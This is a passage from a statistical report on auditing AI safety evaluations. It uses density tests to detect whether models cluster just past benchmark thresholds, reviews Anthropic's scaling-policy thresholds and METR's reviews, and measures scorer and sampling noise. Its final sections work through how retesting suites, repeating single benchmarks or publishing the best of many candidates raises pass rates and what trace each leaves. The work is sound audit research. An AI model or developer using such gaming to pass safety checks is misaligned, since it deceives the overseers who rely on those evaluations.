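A jump confined to a short stretch of an edge is also harder to detect because the models along the rest of the edge dilute it, much as models that fail another benchmark dilute the jump in a separate test.

### Distance from the boundary

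The signed distance is easy to compute when every benchmark has a fixed threshold. If a model passes every benchmark, the distance is its smallest score. If it fails any, the distance is minus the square root of the sum of its squared shortfalls. Scores of 3 and 8 on A and B give a signed distance of 3, scores of −3 and 8 give −3, and scores of −3 and −4 give −5. The auditor then runs any one-score density test on the signed distances, with a threshold of 0.

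A test on signed distance to the boundary includes every model near the boundary, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. In Crippa's simulations without jumps, such tests rejected in 3.6 to 5.2 percent of samples, closer to the intended 5 percent than the chi-square test's rejection rate.

However, the result depends on the units. Suppose A is scored in percentage points and B is scored from 0 to 1. A model that passes A by 5 points and B by 0.3 has a signed distance of 0.3, which comes entirely from B. Relative to the range of possible scores, the model is much closer to failing A. In these units, almost all the models close to the boundary are close to B's threshold, so a jump at A's threshold has little effect on the test.

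Dividing each score by its standard deviation is a common remedy, but it doesn't always help. When Crippa simulated manipulation of only one of two scores, the signed-distance test had less power than the chi-square test, and standardising the scores reduced its power further.

The choice of units also matters in real data. In Brazil, municipalities received 50 percent more funding for a family health programme if they had fewer than 30,000 inhabitants and a human development index below 0.70. Crippa tested these figures for manipulation. A signed-distance test gave a p-value of 0.19 in the original units and 0.38 after standardising, and the chi-square test gave 0.49. None of these results indicates manipulation, but if the evidence were stronger, the choice of units could change the conclusion.

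Samiahulin points out that equal weights need not give the most powerful test. If the jumps are all on one part of the boundary, a scale that gives this part more weight will detect them more easily. But an auditor would have to fix the weights before looking at the results, because trying several scales and reporting the most significant result would produce false alarms.

Jumps that offset each other remain a problem whatever units are used. Crippa simulated two independent scores, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The simulation moved some cases from just below the first score's threshold to the same distance above it, and moved the same proportion of cases from just above the second score's threshold to the same distance below it. Moves into and out of the passing region therefore balanced at each distance from the boundary. With 2,000 cases, the signed-distance tests rejected no more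 often than they would have without manipulation, regardless of how many cases moved. The chi-square and Bonferroni tests became more powerful as more cases moved, because they measure the two scores' jumps separately.

In unusual cases, signed distance can also produce a jump that isn't in the joint density. In an example by Bugni and colleagues, part of the failing region is a line with passing cases on both sides. The cases close to this line all have small positive distances, and no failing cases there have matching negative distances. The density of the signed distance is therefore twice as high just above 0 as just below it, although the joint density is smooth. Ordinary pass marks don't create such a line, but a rule that excluded a very narrow range of scores could come close.

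### Counting passes in clusters

To detect jumps that cancel or that affect only a short stretch, a test has to keep track of where on the boundary each model lies. The test by Bugni and colleagues does this without estimating any density. It extends the sign test from a single threshold to the whole boundary, and its null hypothesis is the joint null. The procedure is as follows:

1. Select the q models closest to the boundary. For each one, record whether it passes and which point of the boundary is nearest to it.
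2. Group these boundary points into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k groups so that each point is close to the average of its group. Repeat this for every k from 1 to q.
3. In each cluster, compute √m × |s − 1/2|, where m is the number of models in the cluster and s is the share of them that pass. The test statistic is the largest of these values over all clusters and all k.
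4. Keep the clusters fixed, replace each model's result with the toss of a fair coin, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this thousands of times. The test rejects at the 5 percent level if the real statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

For example, a cluster of 16 models of which 13 pass has a value of 4 × 0.3125, or 1.25. A cluster of 100 models of which 60 pass has a value of 10 × 0.1, or 1.0, so the smaller cluster is stronger evidence. With q = 200, the test examines 20,100 clusters, many of them overlapping or identical. Some will look unbalanced by chance, but the test allows for this by running the same search on the simulated coin tosses.

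Bugni and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data with two scores. With the signs arranged so that higher is safer, the scores are independent and normal, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Samples range from 500 to 5,000 cases, q from 50 to 200, and the significance level is 10 percent. One design has no manipulation. In the other three, 4 percent of the cases come from a different distribution:

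- *Localised:* all the extra cases lie in a small rectangle just inside the passing region.
- *Widespread:* the extra cases lie just inside the passing region along both edges.
- *Offsetting:* half of the extra cases lie just inside the passing region along one edge and half lie just outside it along the other.

For comparison, they also ran a one-cluster version, which is a sign test on the signed distance. The full test had very high power against localised manipulation at every sample size, and the one-cluster version did worse. The full test also had good power against offsetting manipulation, while the one-cluster version had none. The one-cluster version was slightly better only against widespread manipulation, because splitting a uniform excess into clusters weakens the evidence.

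In the localised design, the extra cases make the density about 12 times as high just inside the passing region as just outside it. In the widespread design, the density roughly doubles. These are large jumps, so the simulations provide little information about a smaller local excess of, say, 50 percent.

Without manipulation, the rejection rate approached the intended 10 percent as the sample grew, except when q was too large for the sample. With q = 200 and only 500 cases, the test used 40 percent of the data, including many cases far from the boundary. The ordinary slope of the density produced imbalances in some clusters, and the test rejected too often because the search picked out the largest imbalance.

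A small q avoids such false alarms but leaves less evidence. The theory behind the test assumes that q stays fixed as the sample grows, so more data brings the selected cases closer to the boundary but doesn't add more of them. The test is therefore not consistent, meaning that its power against a given jump doesn't approach 100 percent in large samples. For example, if the density is 1.5 times as high inside the boundary as outside, the one-cluster version with q = 200 detects the jump about four times out of five at the 5 percent level, whether the full data set has 100,000 cases or 10 million. Bugni and colleagues leave a rule for choosing q to future work and recommend reporting results for a range of values.

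### Blood pressure, voters and schools

Bugni and colleagues applied the test to three real data sets, using every q from 20 to 200.

The simplest example comes from a health survey in China with 33,495 observations. The examiners told participants they had hypertension if their systolic blood pressure was at least 140 or their diastolic pressure was at least 90. The smallest p-value for any q was about 0.29, so there is no sign of a jump.

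The other two data sets gave significant results. One contains the home locations of 7,523 voters in a New Jersey school district on the border between the Philadelphia and New York television markets. In 2008, voters on the Philadelphia side saw many presidential campaign advertisements and those on the New York side did not. The test rejected throughout the range of q, with p-values mostly close to zero. People probably didn't choose their homes to see or avoid campaign advertisements. A housing estate on one side of the border and a field on the other would also produce a rejection. Bugni and colleagues warn that a rejection shouldn't automatically count as evidence of deliberate manipulation.

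The remaining data set most resembles a set of safety benchmarks. It covers 2,039 schools in Chile, which the government classified as low-performing or not using seven scores. Three were average test results from past years, three were the shares of pupils above a certain mark in those years, and one was an overall quality index. The p-values were mostly above conventional significance levels for small values of q, but fell towards zero as q increased. Bugni and colleagues conclude that there is strong evidence of a jump.

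The p-values for different values of q don't amount to a single valid test, because an auditor who could choose among 181 of them would find a significant one too often. With seven scores, there is a second reason for caution.

### Corners and the number of benchmarks

The fair-coin assumption requires that about half of the models closest to the boundary pass. This holds along a straight edge but not near a corner, where two or more scores are close to their thresholds. The passing region fills only a quarter of the space around a corner with two benchmarks, and an eighth with three. If the selected models are close enough to the boundary, a negligible share of them are near a corner, but with many benchmarks they have to be very close.

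Suppose there are 2,039 models, as many as there are schools in the Chilean data. Their scores are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, all thresholds are 0, and nobody manipulates them. The table shows what share of the models closest to the boundary would pass on average.

| Number of benchmarks | Nearest 20 models | Nearest 200 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48% |
| 7 | 38% | 8% |

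With seven benchmarks and q = 200, the test would reject almost every time. Raising the passing share even to 45 percent would require about 50,000 models.

The Chilean rejection may still be genuine. The seven scores are presumably far from independent, since a school's results tend to be similar from year to year. The government's rule is also more complicated than seven pass marks. But evidence that strengthens as q grows could come from this distortion or from a real jump. Bugni and colleagues note that closeness to the boundary needs more care with so many scores, though their simulations use only two.

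Corners also affect the other distance-based tests, because they make the density of the signed distance fall steeply around 0, and steep slopes can cause false alarms even in tests that fit curves. Crippa's test avoids this problem because it tests one score at a time instead of combining distances, but it has little data to work with. In the example with seven benchmarks, only about 32 of the 2,039 models would pass any given six.

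### Flipping the signs of the jumps

Samiahulin tests the same joint null as Bugni and colleagues but keeps the signed distance. To stop positive and negative jumps from cancelling, the method first estimates which jumps are negative and then reverses them:

1. Divide the models at random into two or more groups, called folds.
2. For each fold, use the models in the other folds to estimate the joint density on both sides of the boundary.
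3. For each model in the fold, find the nearest boundary point. If the estimated density there is lower inside the passing region than outside, flip the sign of the model's signed distance.
4. Estimate the density jump at 0 from the resulting distances, average it over the folds and divide it by its standard error.

Suppose 50 models are close to one stretch of the boundary, and 35 of them pass and 15 fail. Another 50 are close to a second stretch, where 15 pass and 35 fail. An ordinary signed-distance test compares 50 passes with 50 fails. Flipping the signs along the second stretch makes the comparison 70 with 30. In general, the test with flipped signs measures the sum of the absolute sizes of the jumps along the whole boundary, which is zero only if there are no jumps.

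The method uses separate folds to determine the signs and the size of the jump. This prevents it from finding jumps in pure noise, because a chance shortfall in one fold does not predict a shortfall in the next. If the same models determined both, every chance shortfall would turn into an excess.

The density estimates in step 2 come from a random forest. Each tree repeatedly cuts the space of scores in half, each time along a randomly chosen score. It then divides the share of models in each cell by the cell's volume, and the forest averages the results of many trees. These estimates can be rough, because only the sign of the jump matters, but wrong signs shrink the measured total. If all the jumps have the same size and the forest gets a quarter of the signs wrong, the measured total is half the true one. If it gets half of them wrong, the measured total is zero.

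Samiahulin tried the test on samples of 1,000 cases with two scores. One design used the density described earlier, whose jumps cancel along each edge, and the other used a flat density without jumps. Because the result depends somewhat on how the cases fall into folds, Samiahulin also averaged it over several random divisions. The table shows how often the test rejected at the 5 percent level.

| Random divisions averaged | Cancelling jumps | No jumps |
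|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.1% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 86.2% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 87.4% | 6.1% |

This result is strong because neither Crippa's test nor an ordinary signed-distance test could detect these jumps at any sample size. But the jumps were large, and false alarms are easiest to avoid when the density is flat. The density simulations include no steep slopes and at most two scores.

In real data from the Brazilian health programme, Samiahulin tested four overlapping subsets of the municipalities and again found no sign of manipulation, with p-values between 0.33 and 0.43. Three of the four estimates were negative, although the quantity being estimated, a sum of absolute jumps, can't be. Negative estimates are to be expected when the true sum is zero or close to it.

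*Global Testing for Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Samiahulin, 2026) documents a free R implementation. The user must supply the scores, the pass or fail results, the nearest boundary point for each case, and a description of the passing and failing regions, including the limits of the possible scores. For fixed pass marks, this takes a few lines of code. By default, the software uses two folds and one random division. In simulations, using at least ten divisions increases power considerably and hardly affects the false alarm rate.

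Bugni and colleagues describe their test as the first for boundaries of any shape, but Samiahulin's, published six months earlier, also works for general boundaries. Neither paper compares the two tests. The cluster test should detect Samiahulin's cancelling jumps, because the share of models that pass rises steadily from 0 at one end of each edge to 1 at the other, so clusters at the two ends would be clearly unbalanced. The cluster test also shows where the imbalance is. The flipped distances give only a total, though the forest's estimates could roughly indicate the location.

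### Which manipulation each test can detect

Like any density test, all four miss manipulation that leaves the joint density smooth. Crippa points out that this can happen even when people aim directly at the boundary. If students study just enough to expect a result exactly on the boundary, luck on the day still spreads their results smoothly over both sides.

The table compares the tests and splits offsetting manipulation into two cases. "Between edges" means that the jumps on different benchmarks have opposite signs. "Along one edge" means that the jump on one benchmark changes sign depending on the scores on the other benchmarks. An asterisk marks an answer that follows from how the test works but isn't checked directly by the papers' simulations or power calculations.

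| Test | Widespread | Localised | Offsetting between edges | Offsetting along one edge | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crippa | Yes, especially if several benchmarks have jumps | Weakly* | Yes | No* | No* |
| Signed distance | Yes, but depends on units | Weakly | No | No* | No* |
| Bugni and colleagues | Yes, slightly less well than with one cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes* | No* |
| Samiahulin | Yes* | Yes, if the forest finds the right signs* | Yes* | Yes | No* |

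## How safety evaluations set thresholds and combine results

A density test needs numerical scores, a fixed threshold and many models that score near it. Safety evaluations rarely have all three. The thresholds with the most serious consequences are descriptions of dangerous abilities, and company experts judge whether a model has reached them. Public safety benchmarks produce numerical scores, but a bad score often has no fixed consequence.

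### Thresholds written in words

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have their own framework for deciding which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. It also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

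Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the AI system can do | Numbers in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | None |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | A pool of perhaps hundreds of experts; harm at least comparable to COVID-19 |
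| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | None |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Costs within a factor of 5; a doubled rate of progress |

None of these numbers is a pass mark on a test. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In the current version of its policy, Anthropic says it still can't specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it suggests that earlier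 thresholds that are easier to measure might be useful.

Anthropic also changed its threshold definitions in 2026, revising the one for automated R&D in April and July and the one for novel weapons in May. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI tools. An auditor who pooled judgements from before and after such a change would be mixing two different thresholds.

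### Who runs the tests and who decides

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has deployed. Its own experts assess the risks and write the draft, and other employees comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs approval from both only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the same risk.

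Anthropic runs its own evaluations and, when it considers this appropriate, brings in outsiders such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September 2026 (METR, 2026). Its assessment relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and on background information about earlier models. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

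Outsiders may also test a different model from the one the public receives. METR (2026) reports observing an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the model's release on November 9.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic's policy requires external review only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

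### One crossing or the whole picture

Each of the four thresholds has its own safeguards, so a model that crosses one needs those safeguards even if it is below the other three. A model below all four is in the passing region, but leaving that region does not automatically block a release. Anthropic has its own plan for each threshold, and it says it can't commit alone to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

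Experts weigh many results together when judging a single threshold. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model, Anthropic judged that the model could help make known biological or chemical weapons but fell short of the threshold for novel ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the set of evaluations, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

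If one serious weakness is "disqualifying", meaning that it is enough to keep a model below the threshold, then a model crosses only if it is dangerous on every component. In a joint test with two components, the safe models then fill three quadrants of the plane instead of one, and the L-shaped boundary surrounds the dangerous corner instead of the safe one. The result on A changes the verdict only for models that are dangerous on B, so a conditional test would have to keep only those models.

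Some judgements have no scores to combine in this way. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case that misalignment poses little risk consists of eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Test results may support or weaken a claim, but the reader has to judge the argument as a whole.

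### The doubling of AI progress

Of the four thresholds, automated R&D comes closest to a score with a numerical threshold. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects a rate of progress at least twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
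- The rate is also at least twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over three or more generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

Doubling here means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, which may speed up progress by less.

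The threshold for dramatic acceleration is crossed only when all its conditions hold together, so a company's progress could double without crossing it if the cause were more staff or more computers. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, though it believed AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued.

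The table follows Anthropic's judgements through 2026. The first concerns an older threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic assessed | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not crossed, but increasingly difficult to rule out |
| August | Progress up to mid-July | Accelerating by less than a factor of 2 |
| September 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Well below human researchers; acceleration in line with current trends |
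| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed, but uncertain |
| November 10 | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Crossed |

The February judgement required more subjective assessments than Anthropic would have liked. The September 1 entry comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. The last two entries, which Zinner compares, are only a day apart but don't contradict each other, because one is about a single model and the other is a forecast. Anthropic announced the forecast in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, without specifying which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

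Only the August judgement has a published number that an auditor could compare with the threshold. That number is an acceleration of 1.97, which METR, not the company, calculated from figures in the unredacted Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

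Subtracting this score of 1.97 from the threshold of 2, so that higher means safer, gives 0.03. In the policy's example, a score of 1.97 would correspond to a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. A slightly different way of measuring progress, or of estimating what it would have been without AI, could easily put the result above the threshold. A result this close isn't evidence of manipulation, because a quantity that rises steadily towards 2 has to pass through 1.97 at some point.

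It makes sense to allow forecasts because benchmarks measure models after the research that produced them is finished, so a company that waited for a clear trend would decide too late. But an auditor who compares a forecast, rather than a score, with a threshold has to rely on the company's own reasoning.

### Counting models and thresholds

Anthropic released at least ten new models between February and November 2026: Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in April, Opus 4.8 in May, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and Mythos 5.2 in November. This count treats Fable versions as the same models as their Mythos counterparts. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards.

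Even these ten are not ten separate attempts to stay below a threshold. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, and it drew similar conclusions in its cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. If a stronger model has already stayed below a threshold, a later, weaker model will probably stay below it too.

The other counts are even smaller. The policy does not name any evaluation with a fixed numerical pass mark, and 1.97 is the only published figure in the table's history close to a numerical threshold. Ten models a year would be very few for any density test, even if each model had a score for every threshold.

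Benchmark scores are much more plentiful, but most describe the same few models. A density test needs many models measured in the same way, and the 212 scores for Mythos 5.1 are different measurements of a single model.

Many of the capability tests have also become too easy. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of AI research had saturated by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Scores on a saturated test cluster near the maximum, which makes it hard to tell which model is more capable and leaves almost no scores near a threshold set well below the maximum.

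### How a benchmark produces a safety score

Public safety benchmarks have scores but often lack a threshold. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed such benchmarks. One said it was generally unclear what followed from a good or a bad score. The interviewees who worked in industry based their own safety decisions on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, rather than on published benchmarks. Five interviews can't establish how common this is, but they are consistent with Anthropic's policy, under which decisions depend on more than a benchmark result.

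Most safety benchmark scores are simple proportions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79 percent) used the share of answers in one of two categories as their main or only measure. The categories might be harmful and harmless answers, or successful and failed attacks. Benchmarks typically reported the share without a confidence interval. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

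A proportion also doesn't reflect how often users make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. The adjusted estimates are about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 69 per million for hate or toxicity. Both refusal rates would meet a pass mark of 95 percent, even though the adjusted estimates differ by a factor of six.

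Calculating the proportion of harmful answers requires deciding which answers are harmful, and the judge is usually another AI model. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how much this choice matters. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories all came from major AI companies' usage policies, and separated each into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the judge together with its instructions and scale. They then used every scorer to score 13 open-source models' answers to every set of prompts. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers assessed that same answer, so any difference between their scores came from the scoring.

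The differences were large. The table shows the average share of answers that each scorer rated unsafe on prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark.

| Scorer taken from | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The scorers apply different standards. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's counts only answers that give specific harmful details. If a rule allowed at most 30 percent unsafe answers, the same answers would pass with two of the scorers and fail with the other three, based on these average results.

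Changing the prompts also mattered, but apparently less than changing the scorer. The share of unsafe answers had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

The choice of measuring method also affected which models looked safer. The safest and least safe models kept similar ranks throughout, but those in the middle moved around, and one finance model's rank spanned nine positions. A threshold separating acceptable from unacceptable models is likely to fall in that middle range, where scores depend most on the method.

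Scores on capability tests also depend on the method. In its 2024 review of how it had followed its own policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Leaving these out of a test of dangerous abilities can make a model look safer than it is, though Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial error was low.

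### Sampling noise

Even with a fixed scorer, a benchmark score contains some luck. Suppose a model would give a safe answer to 80 percent of all the prompts that a benchmark could have included, and the benchmark contains 100 of them, drawn at random. The standard error of the score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. About 95 percent of such benchmarks would give the model a score between 72 and 88. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 1,600 prompts.

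This is often more than the gap between a pass and a fail. If the pass mark is 80 percent, a model whose true rate is 76 percent passes about one time in five, and a model whose true rate is 84 percent fails about one time in nine. In Lee's argument, this kind of luck keeps the density of honest scores smooth.

The score varies less by chance when a developer reruns the same 100 prompts. If a model always answers 80 of them safely and the other 20 unsafely, the score is 80 every time. If it always answers 60 safely and has an even chance on each of the other 40, the average is still 80, but the standard deviation between runs is about 3.2 points. The 4-point figure also includes variation from the choice of prompts, which stays fixed when the developer reruns the same ones.

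Requiring a model to pass several benchmarks compounds the effect. Suppose a model has a true rate of 84 percent on each of five benchmarks, each with 100 prompts and a pass mark of 80. If chance errors are independent across benchmarks, the model passes all five only about 55 percent of the time, even though its true rate is above the pass mark on every one. A model with a true rate of 76 percent on each would pass all five about 4 times in 10,000.

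## Ways to pass every threshold together and the trace each leaves

A developer can raise the joint pass rate by repeating the whole suite, repeating single benchmarks, choosing among several candidates, or tuning a model towards the tests. A *candidate* is any model version, checkpoint or configuration that the developer could submit for evaluation. Not all of these methods leave a jump in the score density. A jump appears when the decision to stop testing, or to publish, depends on which side of a threshold the scores fall.

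The comparison assumes five benchmarks with independent scores. Each candidate has a 1/2 chance of passing each benchmark, and repeated runs are independent. A candidate therefore has a 1/32 chance, or 3.1 percent, of passing all five in one run of the suite. The figures in the table and the derivations that follow were calculated for this report.

| What the developer does | Pass all five | Density ratio across the joint boundary | Density ratio at each single threshold |
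|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the suite once | 3.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats the whole suite once after any failure | 6.2% | 2.03 | 1.06 |
| Repeats a benchmark once if it is the only failure | 10.9% | 7 | 1.06 |
| Tries each failed benchmark up to three times | 51.3% | 7 | 7 |
| Publishes one of 20 candidates, a passing one if there is any | 47.0% | 27.5 | 2.66 |
| Publishes the one of 20 candidates whose weakest score is highest | 47.0% | 1 | 1 |
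| Raises every score by one standard deviation | 42.2% | 1 | 1 |

### Repeating the whole suite

A *retest* is a new evaluation run made because an earlier one failed. Suppose the developer runs all five benchmarks, runs all five again if any fails, and reports only the last run. Let f(x) be the joint density of a single run's scores at x, and let p be the chance that a single run passes all five benchmarks, here 1/32.

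Inside the passing region, the reported results come from two sources. First runs that passed contribute f(x). Second runs happen with probability 1 − p and contribute (1 − p) f(x). Outside the region, only second runs remain. The reported density is therefore

(2 − p) f(x) inside the passing region, and
(1 − p) f(x) outside it.

The ratio across the joint boundary is (2 − p)/(1 − p) = 63/31, or about 2.03, and the share that passes every threshold is p(2 − p), or 6.2 percent.

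At the threshold of benchmark A alone, the extra first runs count only if they also pass the other four benchmarks, which happens one time in sixteen. If A's density in a single run is f_A, the reported density is (1 − p + 1/16) f_A just above the threshold and (1 − p) f_A just below it, a ratio of 33/31, or about 1.06. This is an extreme case of the diluted jump described earlier, because the density doubles across the whole joint boundary but each separate test has only a 6 percent difference to detect.

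The doubling also applies across the entire passing region, so narrow and comfortable passes both become twice as common. An auditor looking for a cluster of narrow passes would not find one.

Positive correlation between the scores weakens the dilution. If q is the chance of passing the other four benchmarks when A's score is exactly at its threshold, the ratio at that threshold is 1 + q/(1 − p), and positive correlation increases both q and p. The next table assumes normally distributed scores with the same correlation between every pair.

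| Correlation | Pass all five, one run | Pass all five, with retest | Ratio across the joint boundary | Ratio at each single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 6.2% | 2.03 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 30.6% | 2.20 | 1.18 |
| 0.8 | 29.1% | 49.7% | 2.41 | 1.26 |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, the jump at a single threshold is much smaller than the joint jump. In the table, the retest is a fresh draw. If the correlation comes instead from an ability the model keeps from one run to the next, the single-threshold ratios fall slightly, to 1.17 and 1.21. The joint ratio then varies along the boundary but is always at least 2, because it equals 1 + 1/(1 − p), where p is now the average chance of passing among candidates that score at that point.

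All of this assumes that every developer retests. If only one in ten does, the joint ratio drops to 1.10 and the ratio at a single threshold to 1.006.

### Why luck in the second run does not smooth the density

The density jumps in this example even though nobody controls a score, just as it does when students resit an exam until they pass. Ishihara and Sawada proved that such retakes can harm a regression discontinuity design even when the person retaking cannot control the result exactly.

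Their proof distinguishes the latent score, which a student would have if the threshold did not matter, from the recorded score. Manipulation means that the two differ, and it can be precise in two ways. With *precise control*, the person chooses which side of the threshold the recorded score lands on. With *precise decision*, the person decides whether to manipulate based on which side the latent score fell on.

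The next step is to split the students at each recorded score into those who kept their latent score and those who did not. A comparison at the threshold is sound if, within each group, both the density and the average potential outcomes are continuous there. Retaking satisfies this condition for the second group, because luck spreads their new scores over both sides of the threshold. It violates the condition for the first group, because students who just passed keep their score while many who just failed replace theirs by retaking, and those who don't retake may differ from those who do. The density therefore dips just below the threshold, and noise in the second exam cannot fill the dip.

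McCrary's test detects this under what Ishihara and Sawada call the one-sided restriction. This restriction requires that people with precise control push scores only to the passing side, and that people who decide precisely manipulate only after a narrow failure. The density just above the threshold is then at least as high as just below it, and the two are equal only if nobody manipulates precisely in either way. With retakes, the jump equals the share of narrow failures that lead to a retake, multiplied by the latent density. If everybody retakes, the jump equals the latent density, which matches the difference between (2 − p) f(x) and (1 − p) f(x).

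McCrary conjectured a simpler condition, that all manipulation moves scores in the same direction. Ishihara and Sawada give a counterexample with a second, hidden threshold slightly below the pass mark. Students who score below this hidden threshold incur a penalty. Some weak students lift their scores just over the pass mark. Others lift theirs only over the hidden threshold, so they fail without a penalty and can retake. All the manipulation is upward, yet the density at the pass mark can be continuous. A company with an internal alarm level just below a public pass mark might create a similar pattern.

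The theorem concerns a single score. For a suite of benchmarks, the most natural score to use is the signed distance from the joint boundary, because the decision to repeat the suite depends exactly on whether that distance is negative. The theorem also explains the dilution, because a model that fails benchmark B is retested whatever it scores on A, so the decision for that model is not precise with respect to A's threshold. In the example, the decision is precise for only one in sixteen models near that threshold.

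### Repeating single benchmarks

The developer could now repeat only the benchmarks that failed, up to three attempts in total at each, and report the first pass or, if all three fail, the third result. A candidate then passes each benchmark with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8, and all five with probability (7/8)⁵, or 51.3 percent.

The jump is now just as large at each single threshold as across the joint boundary. Just above the threshold, the first, second and third attempts contribute a total density of (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) f_A. Just below it, only third attempts contribute, and the density is f_A/4. The ratio of the two densities is 7, or 2ᵏ − 1 for k attempts. The other scores are independent of this one, so they don't change this ratio.

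This takes slightly less testing than repeating the whole suite once, an average of 8.75 benchmark runs instead of 9.84, but produces about eight times as many joint passes. Separate tests are also better suited to this channel than to any other. But reruns of the same prompts vary less than fresh draws, so a real developer would usually gain less from a third attempt than these figures imply.

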